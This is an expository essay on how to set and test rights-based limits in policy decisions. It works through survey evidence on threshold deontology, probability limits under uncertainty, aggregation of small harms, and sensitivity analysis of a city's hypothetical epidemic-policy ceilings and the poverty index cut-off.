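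Zamir and Medina (2011), also titled *Law, Economics, and Morality*, replies to three other critics, including Larry Alexander. Its general case for formulas still bears on Wonnell's point, since it argues that stating constraints formally makes the analysis more rigorous. Opponents have something definite to attack when an official has to publish K, m and the list of harms that count, rather than say only that the benefit was "large enough".

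This is a good defence of formulas against vague standards. It is weaker when the alternative is an outright ban, as with torture, because a ban leaves officials no parameters to adjust. It also depends on officials choosing the form of override before they see the scores. Otherwise, the city's council could use one form to admit the lockdown and the other to admit phone tracing, and publish its calculations both times.

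### Experiments on ratios of lives

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tested whether people's judgments have thresholds, and what form they take, in *Beyond killing one to save five* (2023). They described a man, Harry, who can save people from a terrorist attack, but only by a plan that kills one or more bystanders. Each participant read one version and rated whether Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should). A later experiment used a more detailed story, in which Bob can destroy a stray missile before it hits a house, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field. The table counts any rating above zero as support for acting.

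| Story | Plan | Average rating | Would act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorist attack (110 people, including a fourth version) | Kill 99 to save 100 | −2.2 | 27% |
| | Kill 1 to save 2 | 0.1 | 48% |
| | Kill 1 to save 100 | 2.2 | 80% |
| Terrorist attack (135 people) | Kill 1 to save 2 | −0.2 | 49% |
| | Kill 10 to save 20 | 0.0 | 48% |
| | Kill 100 to save 200 | 0.3 | 59% |
| Missile (129 people) | Kill 1 to save 2 | 2.0 | 80% |
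| | Kill 10 to save 20 | 2.3 | 80% |
| | Kill 100 to save 200 | 1.9 | 77% |

People who always favour the better outcome, or the fewest killings, would accept all three plans in the first experiment, while absolutists would reject all three. Any mixture of these groups would give each plan about the same share of votes, but the share rose from 27 to 80 percent. About half of the participants must therefore have thought that the numbers matter but that killing still needs a special justification. Threshold deontology is such a view, with a threshold here far below the catastrophes philosophers usually have in mind.

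The results suggest that participants responded to the ratio of lives saed to lives lost more than to the difference between them. Killing 99 to save 100 and killing one to save two both save one life on balance, yet participants judged them very differently. When the ratio stayed at two and the net gain rose from one life to 100, the ratings hardly changed. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that these tests could detect an effect of the difference only if it was fairly large.

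In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues argue that participants were right to use the ratio, because killing 100 people to save 200 seems equivalent to killing one to save two, 100 times over. The argument is persuasive for separate, similar cases. But no plan in these experiments involved more than a few hundred lives, so the results don't answer Wonnell's example about the human race.

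### Risks of killing and chances of saving

Another experiment, with 616 people, replaced certain deaths with risks of death. Participants were about as willing to accept a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people as a certainty of killing one. They seemed to multiply the number of possible deaths by their probability, as in a threshold function based on expected deaths.

Participants treated the chance of saving people differently. In a further experiment with 603 people, 72 percent would kill four people to save five who would otherwise certainly die. Only 27 percent would kill four to remove a 1 percent chance that 500 people would die, although the expected number saved is again five. A function that fits these answers must give uncertain benefits less weight than uncertain harms.

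Nelkin and colleagues also report a preference that appeared only when people compared plans side by side. One plan was certain to kill one bystander, and another had a 25 percent chance of killing four. Both plans would save the same two people and had the same expected number of deaths. When each participant rated only one plan, the two plans received nearly identical ratings. Participants who had to choose between them preferred, on average, to spread the risk over four people.

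Nelkin and colleagues argue that this is consistent, although it looks inconsistent. Someone who rates one plan compares it with doing nothing, while someone who sees both compares them with each other. A person can consistently think that either plan is better than doing nothing and that one is better than the other. The argument works because participants rated whether to carry out a plan. If they had instead given both plans the same score for how good they were, a later preference would have been harder to explain.

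A ceiling applies to each policy separately, so ratings of single policies are more relevant to setting it than comparisons between policies. When the city council chooses among the policies that pass, it needs to know how people compare them, including whether they would rather spread a danger widely than concentrate it on a few patients.

### What survey answers can show about a threshold

If each person has one ratio of lives saved to lives taken at which their answer changes, the first experiment gives a rough distribution of those ratios. About 27 percent of people would kill at a ratio just above 1, another 21 percent would start between there and 2, and 32 percent would start between 2 and 100. The remaining 20 percent would need a ratio above 100 or would never kill. The median is close to 2, although no version of the experiment had more than 30 readers.

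In the missile story, by contrast, 64 percent would kill four people to save five, so the median threshold is below 1.25 lives saved per person killed. Ryazanov and colleagues connect the difference to earlier findings that people are more willing to act when a story is concrete. The stories also differ in a way that many deontologists think matters. Harry's plan works only if the bystander dies, while the people in the field die as a side effect of the explosion. Whichever difference explains the result, a survey's estimate of "the public's threshold" would depend largely on which story it used.

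Such data can still rule out some theories about what people believe. They are evidence against the claim that, by common sense, killing is always wrong unless it prevents a catastrophe, and against the claim that only the net number of lives matters. But they can't establish that a ratio of 2 is right. Ryazanov and colleagues themselves say that a majority's approval doesn't make an act permissible, and that judgments about cases are one kind of evidence to weigh against general principles. The data offer even less guidance for the city, because nobody in these experiments was asked to trade privacy for health.

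### The shadow price of a ceiling

An economist would describe the benefit lost to a stricter ceiling with a shadow price, the rate at which the best attainable benefit rises as the limit is loosened. Suppose the city can impose a curfew of any length, and a curfew with a liberty score of s produces 100s − 80s² points of benefit. With a liberty ceiling of 0.50, the city can get at most 30 points. With a ceiling of 0.51, it can get about 30.2. The shadow price at 0.50 is therefore 20 points per unit, or 0.2 points for each 0.01. Lengthening the curfew stops adding benefit at a score of 0.625, so a ceiling above that level has a shadow price of zero.

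With only four policies, the best attainable benefit rises in jumps as the information ceiling is loosened. Raising the ceiling from 0.40 to 0.41 admits no new policy, so the shadow price at 0.40 is zero. Raising it to 0.45 admits phone tracing, which increases the best attainable benefit from 55 points to 70. The 15 points that the city loses by choosing 0.40 over 0.45 are a more useful figure than the shadow price, which could mislead the council into thinking that the ceiling doesn't reduce the benefit at all.

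The economists Ngo Van Long and Vincent Martinet propose to set the levels of rights by weighing them against such costs. Their subject is what each generation owes to later ones, and their rights are minimum levels of things such as consumption or natural resources. Long and Martinet (2016), in *How to Take Rights Seriously*, have society choose these levels and its economic plan together, so as to maximise

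θ × R + (1 − θ) × W.

R is an index of how much the guaranteed levels are worth, W is total welfare, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the relative weight of rights. Making a guarantee stricter can never increase the best attainable W, because it only removes options. In the simplest case, society raises each guarantee until the weighted value of a further small increase equals the weighted loss of welfare it would cause. *Combining Rights and Welfarism* (Long and Martinet, 2012) describes this as balancing the welfare lost to a threshold against the threshold's "moral worth".

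Guarantees can also conflict with each other, as the city's ceilings would if its only options were phone tracing and the lockdown. On Long and Martinet's approach, the council would compare loosening the ceiling on information by 0.05 with loosening the ceilings on life by 0.07 and liberty by 0.10, and would also consider the difference in benefit.

For the original four policies, suppose the council values each 0.01 of extra strictness on information at r points and leaves the other ceilings alone. A ceiling of 0.40 is five steps stricter than 0.45, so it is worth the lost 15 points only if r is at least 3. But manual tracing scores just 0.25 on information, so the council could promise a ceiling of 0.25 with the same 15-point loss. That gives residents twenty steps of extra protection, which is worth the loss if r is at least 0.75.

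The method would therefore never choose 0.40. Long and Martinet prove more generally that if a stricter guarantee would still have some value, the existing one must restrict what society does at some point. Otherwise, society could make the guarantee stricter without giving anything up.

### Setting a limit and applying it

A defender of rights may object that a limit chosen by how much benefit it gives up is no longer a constraint based on rights. Nozick's side constraints are supposed to restrict the pursuit of benefit, but here the benefit determines how strict they are. Long and Martinet rule out absolute priority for rights by assumption, and they suggest reading θ as the political weight of people who care about things other than welfare. A right would then become weaker when its supporters lose influence, which is when people are most likely to need it.

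The usual reply is that setting a limit differs from applying it. A legislature can consider travel times when it sets a speed limit, but a driver can't justify speeding by showing that a particular journey was worth it. Long and Martinet likewise treat rights, once chosen, as collective constraints on everything society does. On this view, the city could consider costs when it wrote the ceiling into law, then reject any policy that exceeded it, regardless of the policy's benefit.

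For a single decision, the reply fails. The best ceiling under this method is always the chosen policy's own score, as with 0.25 for manual tracing. If making the ceiling 0.01 stricter is always worth r points, choosing the ceiling and the policy together gives the same result as subtracting r points for each 0.01 of harm and picking the policy with the highest total. The ceiling then works as a weight and gives residents no protection beyond what that weight already provides.

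The reply is much better for a ceiling that has to last through many epidemics. In some epidemics the ceiling will exclude the best policy, and in others it will make no difference. In Long and Martinet's model, the cost of a right is the sum of its shadow costs over all the times when it restricts what society does, with later costs discounted. If phone tracing would add 15 points in one epidemic out of ten and nothing in the others, the average loss from the ceiling is 1.5 points per epidemic. A council could accept that average loss in advance and then keep to the ceiling in the one epidemic where the loss is 15 points.

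The council also has to resist recalculating the ceiling. Long and Martinet admit that a society that repeated the exercise later would generally choose different levels, because its resources and the costs of each right would have changed, and they regard some revision as an improvement. But if the council recalculates whenever the ceiling becomes hard to keep, it is once again setting the limit as it applies it, and the ceiling stops constraining decisions just when someone has a strong reason to break it.

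Avoiding the loss from a stricter limit is easier to accept as a reason for choosing within a range that the purpose of the right has already fixed. If that range runs from 0.35 to 0.50, the 15 points are a good reason to prefer 0.45 to 0.40, and the council gives up nothing that the right was meant to protect. If the range ends at 0.44, the council should accept losing the 15 points to respect the right, unless the benefit reaches the override level.

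## Uncertain scores and small harms that add up

So far the city has treated its scores as known, but nobody can be sure how badly phone tracing would harm residents' control over their information, because that depends partly on whether someone steals the records. The council therefore has to decide how to apply the ceiling. It could compare the ceiling with the expected score (the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities) or with the worst plausible score, or it could limit the probability that the score will exceed the ceiling.

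### Three rules for an uncertain score

Suppose the information scores for manual tracing and phone tracing are averages, and each policy has a 10 percent chance that hackers will publish its records. All the other scores are certain.

| Policy | Information score without a leak | Information score with a leak | Expected score | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: advice only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 |
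| B: testing with manual contact tracing | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 55 |
| C: compulsory phone tracing | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 70 |

The council's choice depends on how it applies its ceiling of 0.40 to uncertain scores. If it applies the ceiling to the expected score, it adopts B, as before. If it applies the ceiling to the worst plausible score, the possible leak rules out both kinds of tracing and leaves only A. If it accepts any policy with at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding the ceiling, B and C both pass and it adopts C. (The lockdown still fails on life and liberty.)

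Only the expected score reflects both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) defends a rule of this kind that first removes every act whose expected violation of duty is too large and then selects the most beneficial of the rest. But averaging requires an interval scale, and a mild score in the likely case can offset a terrible one in the unlikely case. A policy with a 30 percent chance of scoring 0.99 and a 70 percent chance of scoring 0.14 has an expected score of 0.395, which is within the ceiling.

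The probability rule needs only the order of the outcomes, but it ignores how far a score exceeds the ceiling. A 10 percent chance of a score of 0.41 counts the same as a 10 percent chance of 0.99.

The worst-case rule depends on what "plausible" means. If a score is plausible when the policy has more than a 1 percent chance of reaching or exceeding it, the worst-case rule is the same as the probability rule with a limit of 1 percent. If every possible score counts, hardly any policy will pass. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) gives the example of people who must avoid any risk of breaking a promise. Anything they do might break a promise they have forgotten, so they are not allowed to do anything.

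An analyst can also go wrong by ignoring unlikely outcomes one at a time. In Barrington's example, two commanders each want to test a missile that has a 0.4 percent chance of hitting civilians, and both ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3 percent. The first missile could hit a building with 100 people, so its commander is not allowed to fire. The second could hit either a building with 99 people or one with 101, at 0.2 percent each, so its commander ignores both outcomes and fires. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, makes the same objection using a firefighter who could divide "the weather turns bad" into ever more specific kinds of bad weather. The city can avoid this mistake by adding up the probabilities of all the scores above the ceiling and comparing the total with its limit.

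Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, proposes a measure of risk that cannot be divided into smaller risks. Suppose someone who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward has an 80 percent chance of infection. The chance for any single second is only about 0.02 percent. Smith's "normic" risk instead depends on how much explanation an outcome would need. Infection in the first second would need no special explanation, so the normic risk for that second is as high as for the whole hour.

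This prevents people from dividing a risk until it looks negligible, but normic risks also don't accumulate. Under Smith's axioms, the risk that at least one of several things goes wrong equals the largest of their separate risks. A hundred programmes that could each harm someone only through a freak accident would together be no riskier than the riskiest of them. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) answers critics who object that risks "add up", but argues only that reinterpreting the theory avoids their criticisms "to an extent". A city that runs many programmes at once should keep using probabilities.

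### Deriving a limit of 50 percent

Tarsney asks why a probability limit should take one value rather than another, and tries to derive one. In the example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. The probability that they made the promise is p. To someone who thinks promises are absolute, keeping one is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom.

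Tarsney compares how likely each act is to reach each level of outcome. Helping has the better chance of the best outcome, a kept promise, and is certain to avoid the worst. Going to the game can have the better chance only of an outcome at least as good as enjoying the game without breaking a promise. That chance is 1 − p for going and p for helping, since a kept promise is better still. If p is 0.5 or more, helping is at least as likely as going to reach every level, so the person should help.

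This is a rare exact cut-off that follows from an argument, and the argument requires only a ranking of outcomes. But 50 percent is very lenient. As Tarsney admits, it seems wrong for a judge to disregard a 49 percent chance that a defendant is innocent. The limit is also the same for white lies as for killing, and it falls to 40 percent if there is a one in three chance that the team will lose and spoil the afternoon. Tarsney presents it as a minimum requirement, to which people may add stricter principles, though they would have to justify the numbers in those principles separately.

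### Two skiers

The best-known objection to probability limits comes from Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches that will each kill ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The bystander believes that people may kill someone who attacks others on purpose, but may never kill an innocent person who threatens others by accident.

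Suppose each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the bystander's limit is 5 percent. Each shot is within the limit, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 percent, so shooting both exceeds it. The same happens if the city runs two independent programmes that each have a 4 percent chance of violating a right. Each programme is permissible whether or not the city runs the other, yet running both is not. If one bullet could hit both skiers, firing it would also exceed the limit, but it is hard to believe that using two bullets instead would make the killings permissible.

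The philosophers Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the constraint protects individuals, so the limit should apply to the risk that each person faces. Neither skier's chance of being wrongly killed exceeds 4 percent, and shooting one does not raise the other's. The bystander may therefore shoot both. This also helps explain how a country can have criminal courts even though they are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, since the risk to any particular person is small.

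As Huemer points out, this reply fails when both risks fall on the same person. He accepts that such cases are less common, but they are normal for a city, because most of its programmes affect the same residents. If two programmes each have a 4 percent chance of violating a resident's rights, that resident's combined risk is 7.8 percent.

Huemer also shows that a limit on individual risk can favour a massacre. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being a civilian or by having a computer fire a missile at one of ten cities, chosen at random, killing a million civilians. The limit forbids the shot but not the missile, because each civilian in the ten cities has only a 10 percent chance of dying. A separate limit on total deaths, like the one used for large nuclear accidents, would rule out the missile. But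 two acts could each stay below that limit and exceed it together, so the skiers' problem would return.

Another solution is to apply the limit to everything an agent does, taken together. Huemer objects that if a jury had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence, it would have to be about 99 percent sure of the next defendant's guilt, while a new jury would need only 95 percent. This objection is strong for juries, because a defendant's verdict shouldn't depend on the jurors' earlier cases, but much weaker for programmes that affect the same people. The US Census Bureau already adds up the privacy losses from its separate releases, and it isn't absurd that an earlier release leaves less room for a later one.

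Tarsney would judge each choice separately. A bystander who could shoot either skier alone makes two choices, even if a single bullet carries out both, and so may kill both skiers. But if the only possible shot would hit both, the bystander makes one choice, with a 7.8 percent risk, and must let twenty people die. Tarsney accepts this "extremely counterintuitive" result because absolutists must draw a strange line somewhere. If they allow a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, they would seem to have to allow a thousand such acts, which together are 99.996 percent likely to kill at least one innocent person. The approach is unsuitable for a government because officials can often decide whether to present a plan as one choice or several.

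Lazar would drop the limit and weigh each possible wrong in proportion to its probability. Suppose wrongly killing a skier is as bad as letting 100 people die. One shot then has an expected harm equal to 4 deaths and saves 10 people, while two shots have an expected harm equal to 8 deaths and save 20. If each shot is worth taking, so are both together, however many bullets it takes. This solves the puzzle, but it turns the constraint against killing innocent people into a weight that saving enough lives can exceed. With the same figures, the bystander could shoot a skier known to be innocent to save 101 people.

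In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach try to keep such killings forbidden by putting an upper bound on the total value of benefits. In Barrington's illustration of their model, a wrongful killing counts as −10 million and all benefits together can never exceed 1,000, so no benefit justifies more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing. But the skiers' problem returns. Three acts that each carry a 1 in 20,000 risk have an expected harm of 500 each. A benefit worth 600 would justify any one of them alone, but their combined expected harm is 1,500, which is more than any benefit can be worth. Barrington adds that extra benefits count for almost nothing near the bound. Under a similar bound on the value of saving lives, someone already sure to save 5 million people would rather keep a dollar than save one more.

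### Five small restrictions

Harms that are certain can also add up. Suppose the city adopts five measures that each score 0.12 on liberty, under a ceiling of 0.50. Each passes on its own. The package fails if the analyst adds the scores, which gives 0.60, but passes if the analyst uses the formula 1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵, which gives 0.47.

Adding the scores assumes that each measure takes away the same amount of liberty whatever other measures are in force. The total can also exceed the scale's maximum of 1, since nine measures scoring 0.12 each would total 1.08. The formula assumes that each measure takes away 12 percent of the liberty left by the others, so each further measure does less harm than the one before and the total never reaches 1. Both methods need a scale with equal steps and a zero that means no restriction, which ranked outcomes don't provide.

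Real restrictions may fit neither assumption. If all five measures keep people at home on the same nights, they overlap almost completely, so the package may be barely worse than 0.12. If they instead close the parks, cafés, libraries, places of worship and community halls, each closure alone leaves residents with other places to meet, but all five together leave them with none, so the package could be worse than 0.60. No formula that uses only the five scores can distinguish these cases. The analyst should describe life under the whole package and compare it with the anchors, including the month of night curfew at 0.50.

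### Per person, per programme and per year

People need to know which harms to include before they can add them up. Lazar notes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that it is permissible to drive to the store for popcorn and chocolate despite a tiny risk of killing someone, yet if enough people make enough such trips, a death is certain. Whether driving exceeds a limit on risk therefore depends on whether the limit applies to a single trip, all of one driver's trips, or all the trips in a country.

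The period a limit covers matters just as much. If a programme has a 4 percent chance of violating a right each year, independently of other years, it stays below a yearly limit of 5 percent for as long as it runs. But its risk is 7.8 percent over two years and 34 percent over ten. A limit of 5 percent over a resident's lifetime would rule out a second year of the programme.

A limit on each measure also gives officials a reason to split a policy into parts. Phone tracing scores 0.45 on information, above the ceiling of 0.40, so it fails. Suppose an official instead proposes one programme that records contacts at work and another that records them everywhere else, each with a score of 0.25. Both pass, although together they produce the same records as the original policy. Adding their scores gives 0.50 and the formula gives 0.44, so the pair would fail under either method if the council assessed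 the two programmes together.

A trigger is even easier to avoid. Suppose the city ignores any liberty score below 0.05. Twenty measures that each score 0.04 would never appear in its assessment, but their combined score would be 0.80 by addition or 0.56 by the formula, both above the ceiling of 0.50.

Environmental law has faced this problem. In the 2000s, Madrid's city council rebuilt its M-30 ring road through a series of separate projects, and the campaign group Ecologistas en Acción argued that the council should have assessed the environmental effects of the whole scheme. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not avoid the duty to assess a project by splitting it, and that separate projects must not all escape assessment if together they are likely to have significant effects. The ruling prohibits the simplest form of splitting, but someone still has to decide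 which projects belong together. A city responding to an epidemic could count all its measures against that epidemic together, whichever department proposes them.

A ceiling of 0.40 therefore has no definite meaning until the council also decides how to treat uncertainty, whose harm to count, which measures to score together and over what period. For example, it could rule that all its epidemic measures in any one year, scored as a single package, may not have an expected information score above 0.40. Scoring them separately would allow the divided version of phone tracing, just as raising the ceiling to 0.45 would allow the original.

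## Testing whether the decision depends on the cut-off

A council that can't explain why its information ceiling should be 0.40 instead of 0.41 can still test whether the choice affects which policy is recommended. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs of a decision method to see when its recommendation changes. A switch point is a cut-off value at which the recommended policy changes. If the nearest switch point is far from the chosen ceiling, the council can adopt a policy without first deciding between 0.40 and 0.41.

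### Moving one ceiling at a time

The easiest test is to move one ceiling and leave the other two where the city set them. The city's ceilings are 0.15 for life, 0.50 for liberty and 0.40 for information, and under them it adopts policy B, which is testing with manual contact tracing. The table treats the policies' scores as certain.

| Ceiling that moves | City adopts A (advice only) | City adopts B (manual tracing) | City adopts C (phone tracing) |
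| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life | below 0.10 | 0.10 and above | never |
| Liberty | below 0.30 | 0.30 and above | never |
| Information | below 0.25 | from 0.25 to just under 0.45 | 0.45 and above |

The decision can switch only where a ceiling crosses one of the policies' scores. When the life ceiling falls below 0.10, B fails, and since C and D already exceed other ceilings, only A is left. If a ceiling falls below A's score, no policy passes. When the information ceiling reaches 0.45, phone tracing passes and becomes the chosen policy.

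These results look reassuring, because the council would have to cut a ceiling by at least a third to lose B, and only one switch point, at 0.45, is close to a chosen value. An error in a score would have the same effect as a change in a ceiling, so phone tracing would also be chosen if the analyst had overstated its information score by 0.05.

The lockdown, D, has the largest benefit but does not appear in the table. It is allowed only if the life ceiling is at least 0.22 and the liberty ceiling is at least 0.60, so it is still ruled out when the analyst raises only one of them.

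### Moving all three together

A councillor who doubts one ceiling probably doubts the others too, so suppose the analyst varies all three independently, with every value in each range equally likely. The life ceiling ranges from 0.05 to 0.25, the liberty ceiling from 0.25 to 0.65 and the information ceiling from 0.20 to 0.50. With four policies, we can calculate exactly how often each one wins. For a complicated model, a computer would draw thousands of random combinations and count the wins.

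B scores 0.10 on life. The range for the life ceiling is 0.20 wide, and B passes if the ceiling falls in the top 0.15 of that range, so its chance of passing is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. We calculate the other chances in the same way. Because the ceilings are independent, we multiply the chances in each row to find the chance of passing all three.

| Admissible policies | Life | Liberty | Information | All three |
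| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.547 |
| C | 1 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.019 |
| Both B and C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.094 |
| Both B and D | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.833 | 0.016 |
| B, C and D | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.003 |

D wins whenever it passes, which is 2 percent of the time. C wins when it passes and D doesn't. B passes whenever C and D both pass, so the last row gives the overlap between C and D, and C's share is 0.125 − 0.003 = 0.122, or 12 percent. B wins when it passes and neither C nor D does. The cases in which all three pass are included in both B's overlap with C and its overlap with D, so we subtract both overlaps and add those cases back once, which gives 0.547 − 0.094 − 0.016 + 0.003 = 0.440, or 44 percent. A always passes, so it wins the remaining 42 percent.

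B is therefore selected in less than half of the combinations, only slightly more often than a policy with little more than a third of its benefit. The earlier test did not show this. Over the same ranges, B remained the choice in 75 percent of the life range, 87.5 percent of the liberty range and 67 percent of the information range. But B has to meet all three ceilings at once, and at least one of them excludes it in 45 percent of combinations. In most of those, the city can only issue advice.

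### Corners of the cube

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis*, made a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. Three inputs, each with a range of length 1, form a cube. Moving one input from the centre takes us at most to the middle of a face, never to a corner. All the points we can reach lie inside the sphere that touches the faces. This sphere fills π/6 of the cube, or 52 percent. With ten inputs, the corresponding share is 0.25 percent.

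Even those figures overstate the method's coverage, because the test covers only a few lines inside the sphere. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, a 2025 paper about a model of lithium-ion batteries, describes the figure for ten inputs as "a very generous upper bound".

For example, if we rescale the three ranges to length 1, the nearest point at which the lockdown wins is 0.35 from the centre in the direction of life and 0.375 in the direction of liberty. Its distance from the centre is √(0.35² + 0.375²), or 0.51, so it lies just outside the sphere, which has a radius of 0.5.

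A large unexplored volume doesn't matter if each input only adds its own effect to the result, because an analyst can then work out what happens in the corners from what happens along the lines. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, accept varying one input at a time when the model is proven to be linear. A rule with several ceilings is far from linear, since raising the liberty ceiling to 0.60 doesn't change the result for the lockdown until the life ceiling reaches 0.22.

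Moving a ceiling can change the decision only if the ceiling crosses a policy's score. With four policies, the scores on each right divide its scale into at most five intervals, and any two ceilings in the same interval admit the same policies. The analyst can therefore cover every possible set of three ceilings by checking at most 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cases, without random sampling.

In the published version of their review, Saltelli, Aleksankina and their co-authors found that 42 percent of the highly cited papers they examined failed to explore the range of inputs properly. They suggest several reasons why modellers keep changing one input at a time. Doing so makes the cause of any change in the result obvious, and models tend to crash when several inputs move far from their usual values. A full test can also reveal that the evidence is too weak to support a recommendation, which the client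 may not want to hear.

### Which ceiling deserves the most argument

The shares of 44, 42, 12 and 2 percent show how uncertain the decision is. Saltelli and colleagues call this step "uncertainty analysis" and reserve "sensitivity analysis" for the next one, which estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from each input. Economists often call both steps sensitivity analysis.

The usual tools for dividing it are variance-based indices. Let Y be 1 if the city adopts B and 0 if it adopts anything else, and let X be one of the ceilings. The first-order index of that ceiling is

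S = V(E(Y | X)) / V(Y).

E(Y | X) is B's share of wins when one ceiling is fixed at X and the other two vary. V is the variance, which measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. S is therefore the fraction of the total variance that the council could expect to remove by fixing that ceiling.

B never wins when the information ceiling is below 0.25. It wins 64 percent of the time when the ceiling is between 0.25 and 0.45, and 9 percent of the time when it is 0.45 or above. The variance of these shares, weighted by how often the ceiling falls in each range, is 0.078. The variance of Y is 0.44 × 0.56, or about 0.246, so the index for the information ceiling is 0.078 / 0.246 = 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.27 for life and 0.13 for liberty.

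Those three indices add up to about 0.71. The remaining 0.29 comes from interactions, in which the effect of one ceiling depends on another. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) explains that the full set of indices, including those for interactions, always adds up to one. Tarantola and Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, recommend also calculating a total index for each input, which includes every interaction that input takes part in. The totals here are 0.54 for information, 0.48 for life and 0.31 for liberty. They add up to more than one because each interaction counts for every ceiling involved.

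On these figures, the council should argue about the information ceiling first and the life ceiling soon after. The index for liberty is low because B passes the liberty ceiling in most of the range, so disagreement about that ceiling seldom changes whether the city adopts B. The low index doesn't mean that liberty matters less than the other rights.

### Varying the weights in a vaccination model

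Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to value judgments in an epidemic in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease interventions*. Their model has about 4.4 million people under 70 and 0.6 million aged 70 or over, to match Melbourne during the Omicron wave of COVID-19. Each strategy specifies what share of each age group to vaccinate, and they searched all combinations in steps of two percentage points.

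They scored each strategy on three measures: total days in hospital, how unequally the two groups were burdened by infection, and how unequally they were burdened by the vaccine's side effects. After min-max scaling, they gave the measures weights summing to one and selected the strategy with the lowest weighted total. They then repeated the search across the whole range of weights for three transmission rates.

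At the middle rate, where each infected person would at first infect 3.4 others, one of two strategies was best for almost every choice of weights. The first was to vaccinate everybody. The second was to vaccinate only about 30 percent of the younger group, for whom a dose carries three times the risk of serious side effects, and it left more people in hospital. The second strategy became the best once the weight on equal side effects passed about 0.1. The weight on equal infection burdens made almost no difference.

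At the highest rate of transmission, that weight mattered only when it was close to 1. The model's best strategy was then to withhold the vaccine from everyone under 70, which made the groups more equal by letting the younger group get sicker. At the lowest rate, the best strategy changed more gradually as the weights changed.

Health ministers can use this to see which disagreements affect the choice of strategy. At the middle rate, two ministers who give weights of 0.3 and 0.7 to equal side effects can adopt the same strategy, but two who give weights of 0.05 and 0.15 can't. Ministers can't use the model to decide which side of 0.1 is right, and Zarebski and colleagues state that guidance on choosing the weights is "beyond the scope" of their method.

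The switch point also depends on the facts of the epidemic. In an earlier version of the study, Zarebski and colleagues included a scenario with only enough vaccine for 20 percent of the population. In that scenario, the switch came at a weight of about 0.5. A government that had agreed on a weight of 0.3 would be well below that switch point, but well above the one in the other scenario.

The study varied weights rather than ceilings, which probably explains part of the result. Suppose a government instead set a ceiling on the inequality in side effects and vaccinated everyone aged 70 or over. The younger group's risk per dose is three times as high, so side effects would be equal if the government vaccinated a third of that group. If the ceiling allowed half the inequality that vaccinating everyone causes, the government could vaccinate two-thirds of them. As the ceiling tightened, the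 permitted share would fall gradually from 100 percent to 33 percent. At the middle rate of transmission, most of these compromises would not be selected under any weights, just as B is never selected under weights in the city's example, so a test of weights can miss policies that a ceiling would select.

### Moving the poverty line

Researchers have tested the cut-off in the global Multidimensional Poverty Index much more thoroughly than most limits on harm to rights. The United Nations Development Programme and a research group at Oxford publish the index, which counts a person as poor if their household lacks at least a third, by weight, of ten items, including schooling, electricity and safe drinking water. *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18.3 percent of people in the 109 countries covered are poor by this standard.

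Alkire (2022) tested whether comparisons between countries hold if the cut-off moves from a third down to a fifth or up to a half. Among 104 countries, 5,072 pairs had clearly different levels of poverty at the original cut-off, and 94 percent of those pairs kept their order at both alternatives. The share was lower in Europe and Central Asia (46 of 69 pairs, or 67 percent) and in South Asia (17 of 21, or 81 percent). European and Central Asian countries have little poverty of this kind, and their levels are similar, so a small change can reverse their order.

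The ranking of countries stays fairly stable when the cut-off changes, but the number of people counted as poor does not. In the same data, 10.7 percent of people were poor with a cut-off of a half, 23.2 percent with a third and 38.8 percent with a fifth. The choice therefore matters little to a donor who wants to know which of two countries is poorer, but it could more than triple the number of people a government has to help if it promises help to every poor person. UNDP itself doesn't rank countries by the index, because their surveys come from different years (*MPI 2025 FAQs*, 2025).

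The total can also stay the same while the people affected change. *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Nogales Carvajal, 2019) compares who is counted as poor before and after changing the weights on health, education and living standards. Even when the total hardly moved, the people counted were often different. This matters for rights because a person who loses protection does not benefit when someone else gains it.

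However, a working paper by Gallegos, Yalonetzky and Azpitarte, as described by the Australian research centre Life Course Centre, found that poverty comparisons using measures of this type can be "highly sensitive" to weights and cut-offs. The two findings are compatible, because stability depends on which places an analyst compares and how far the cut-off moves.

### The range needs its own defence

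Whoever chooses the range of cut-offs to test has a lot of influence over the result. Alkire defends the range from a fifth to a half on the grounds that the index already uses a fifth to mark people as vulnerable to poverty and a half to mark them as severely poor. This is better than picking a range just for the test, but the index's designers chose those values too.

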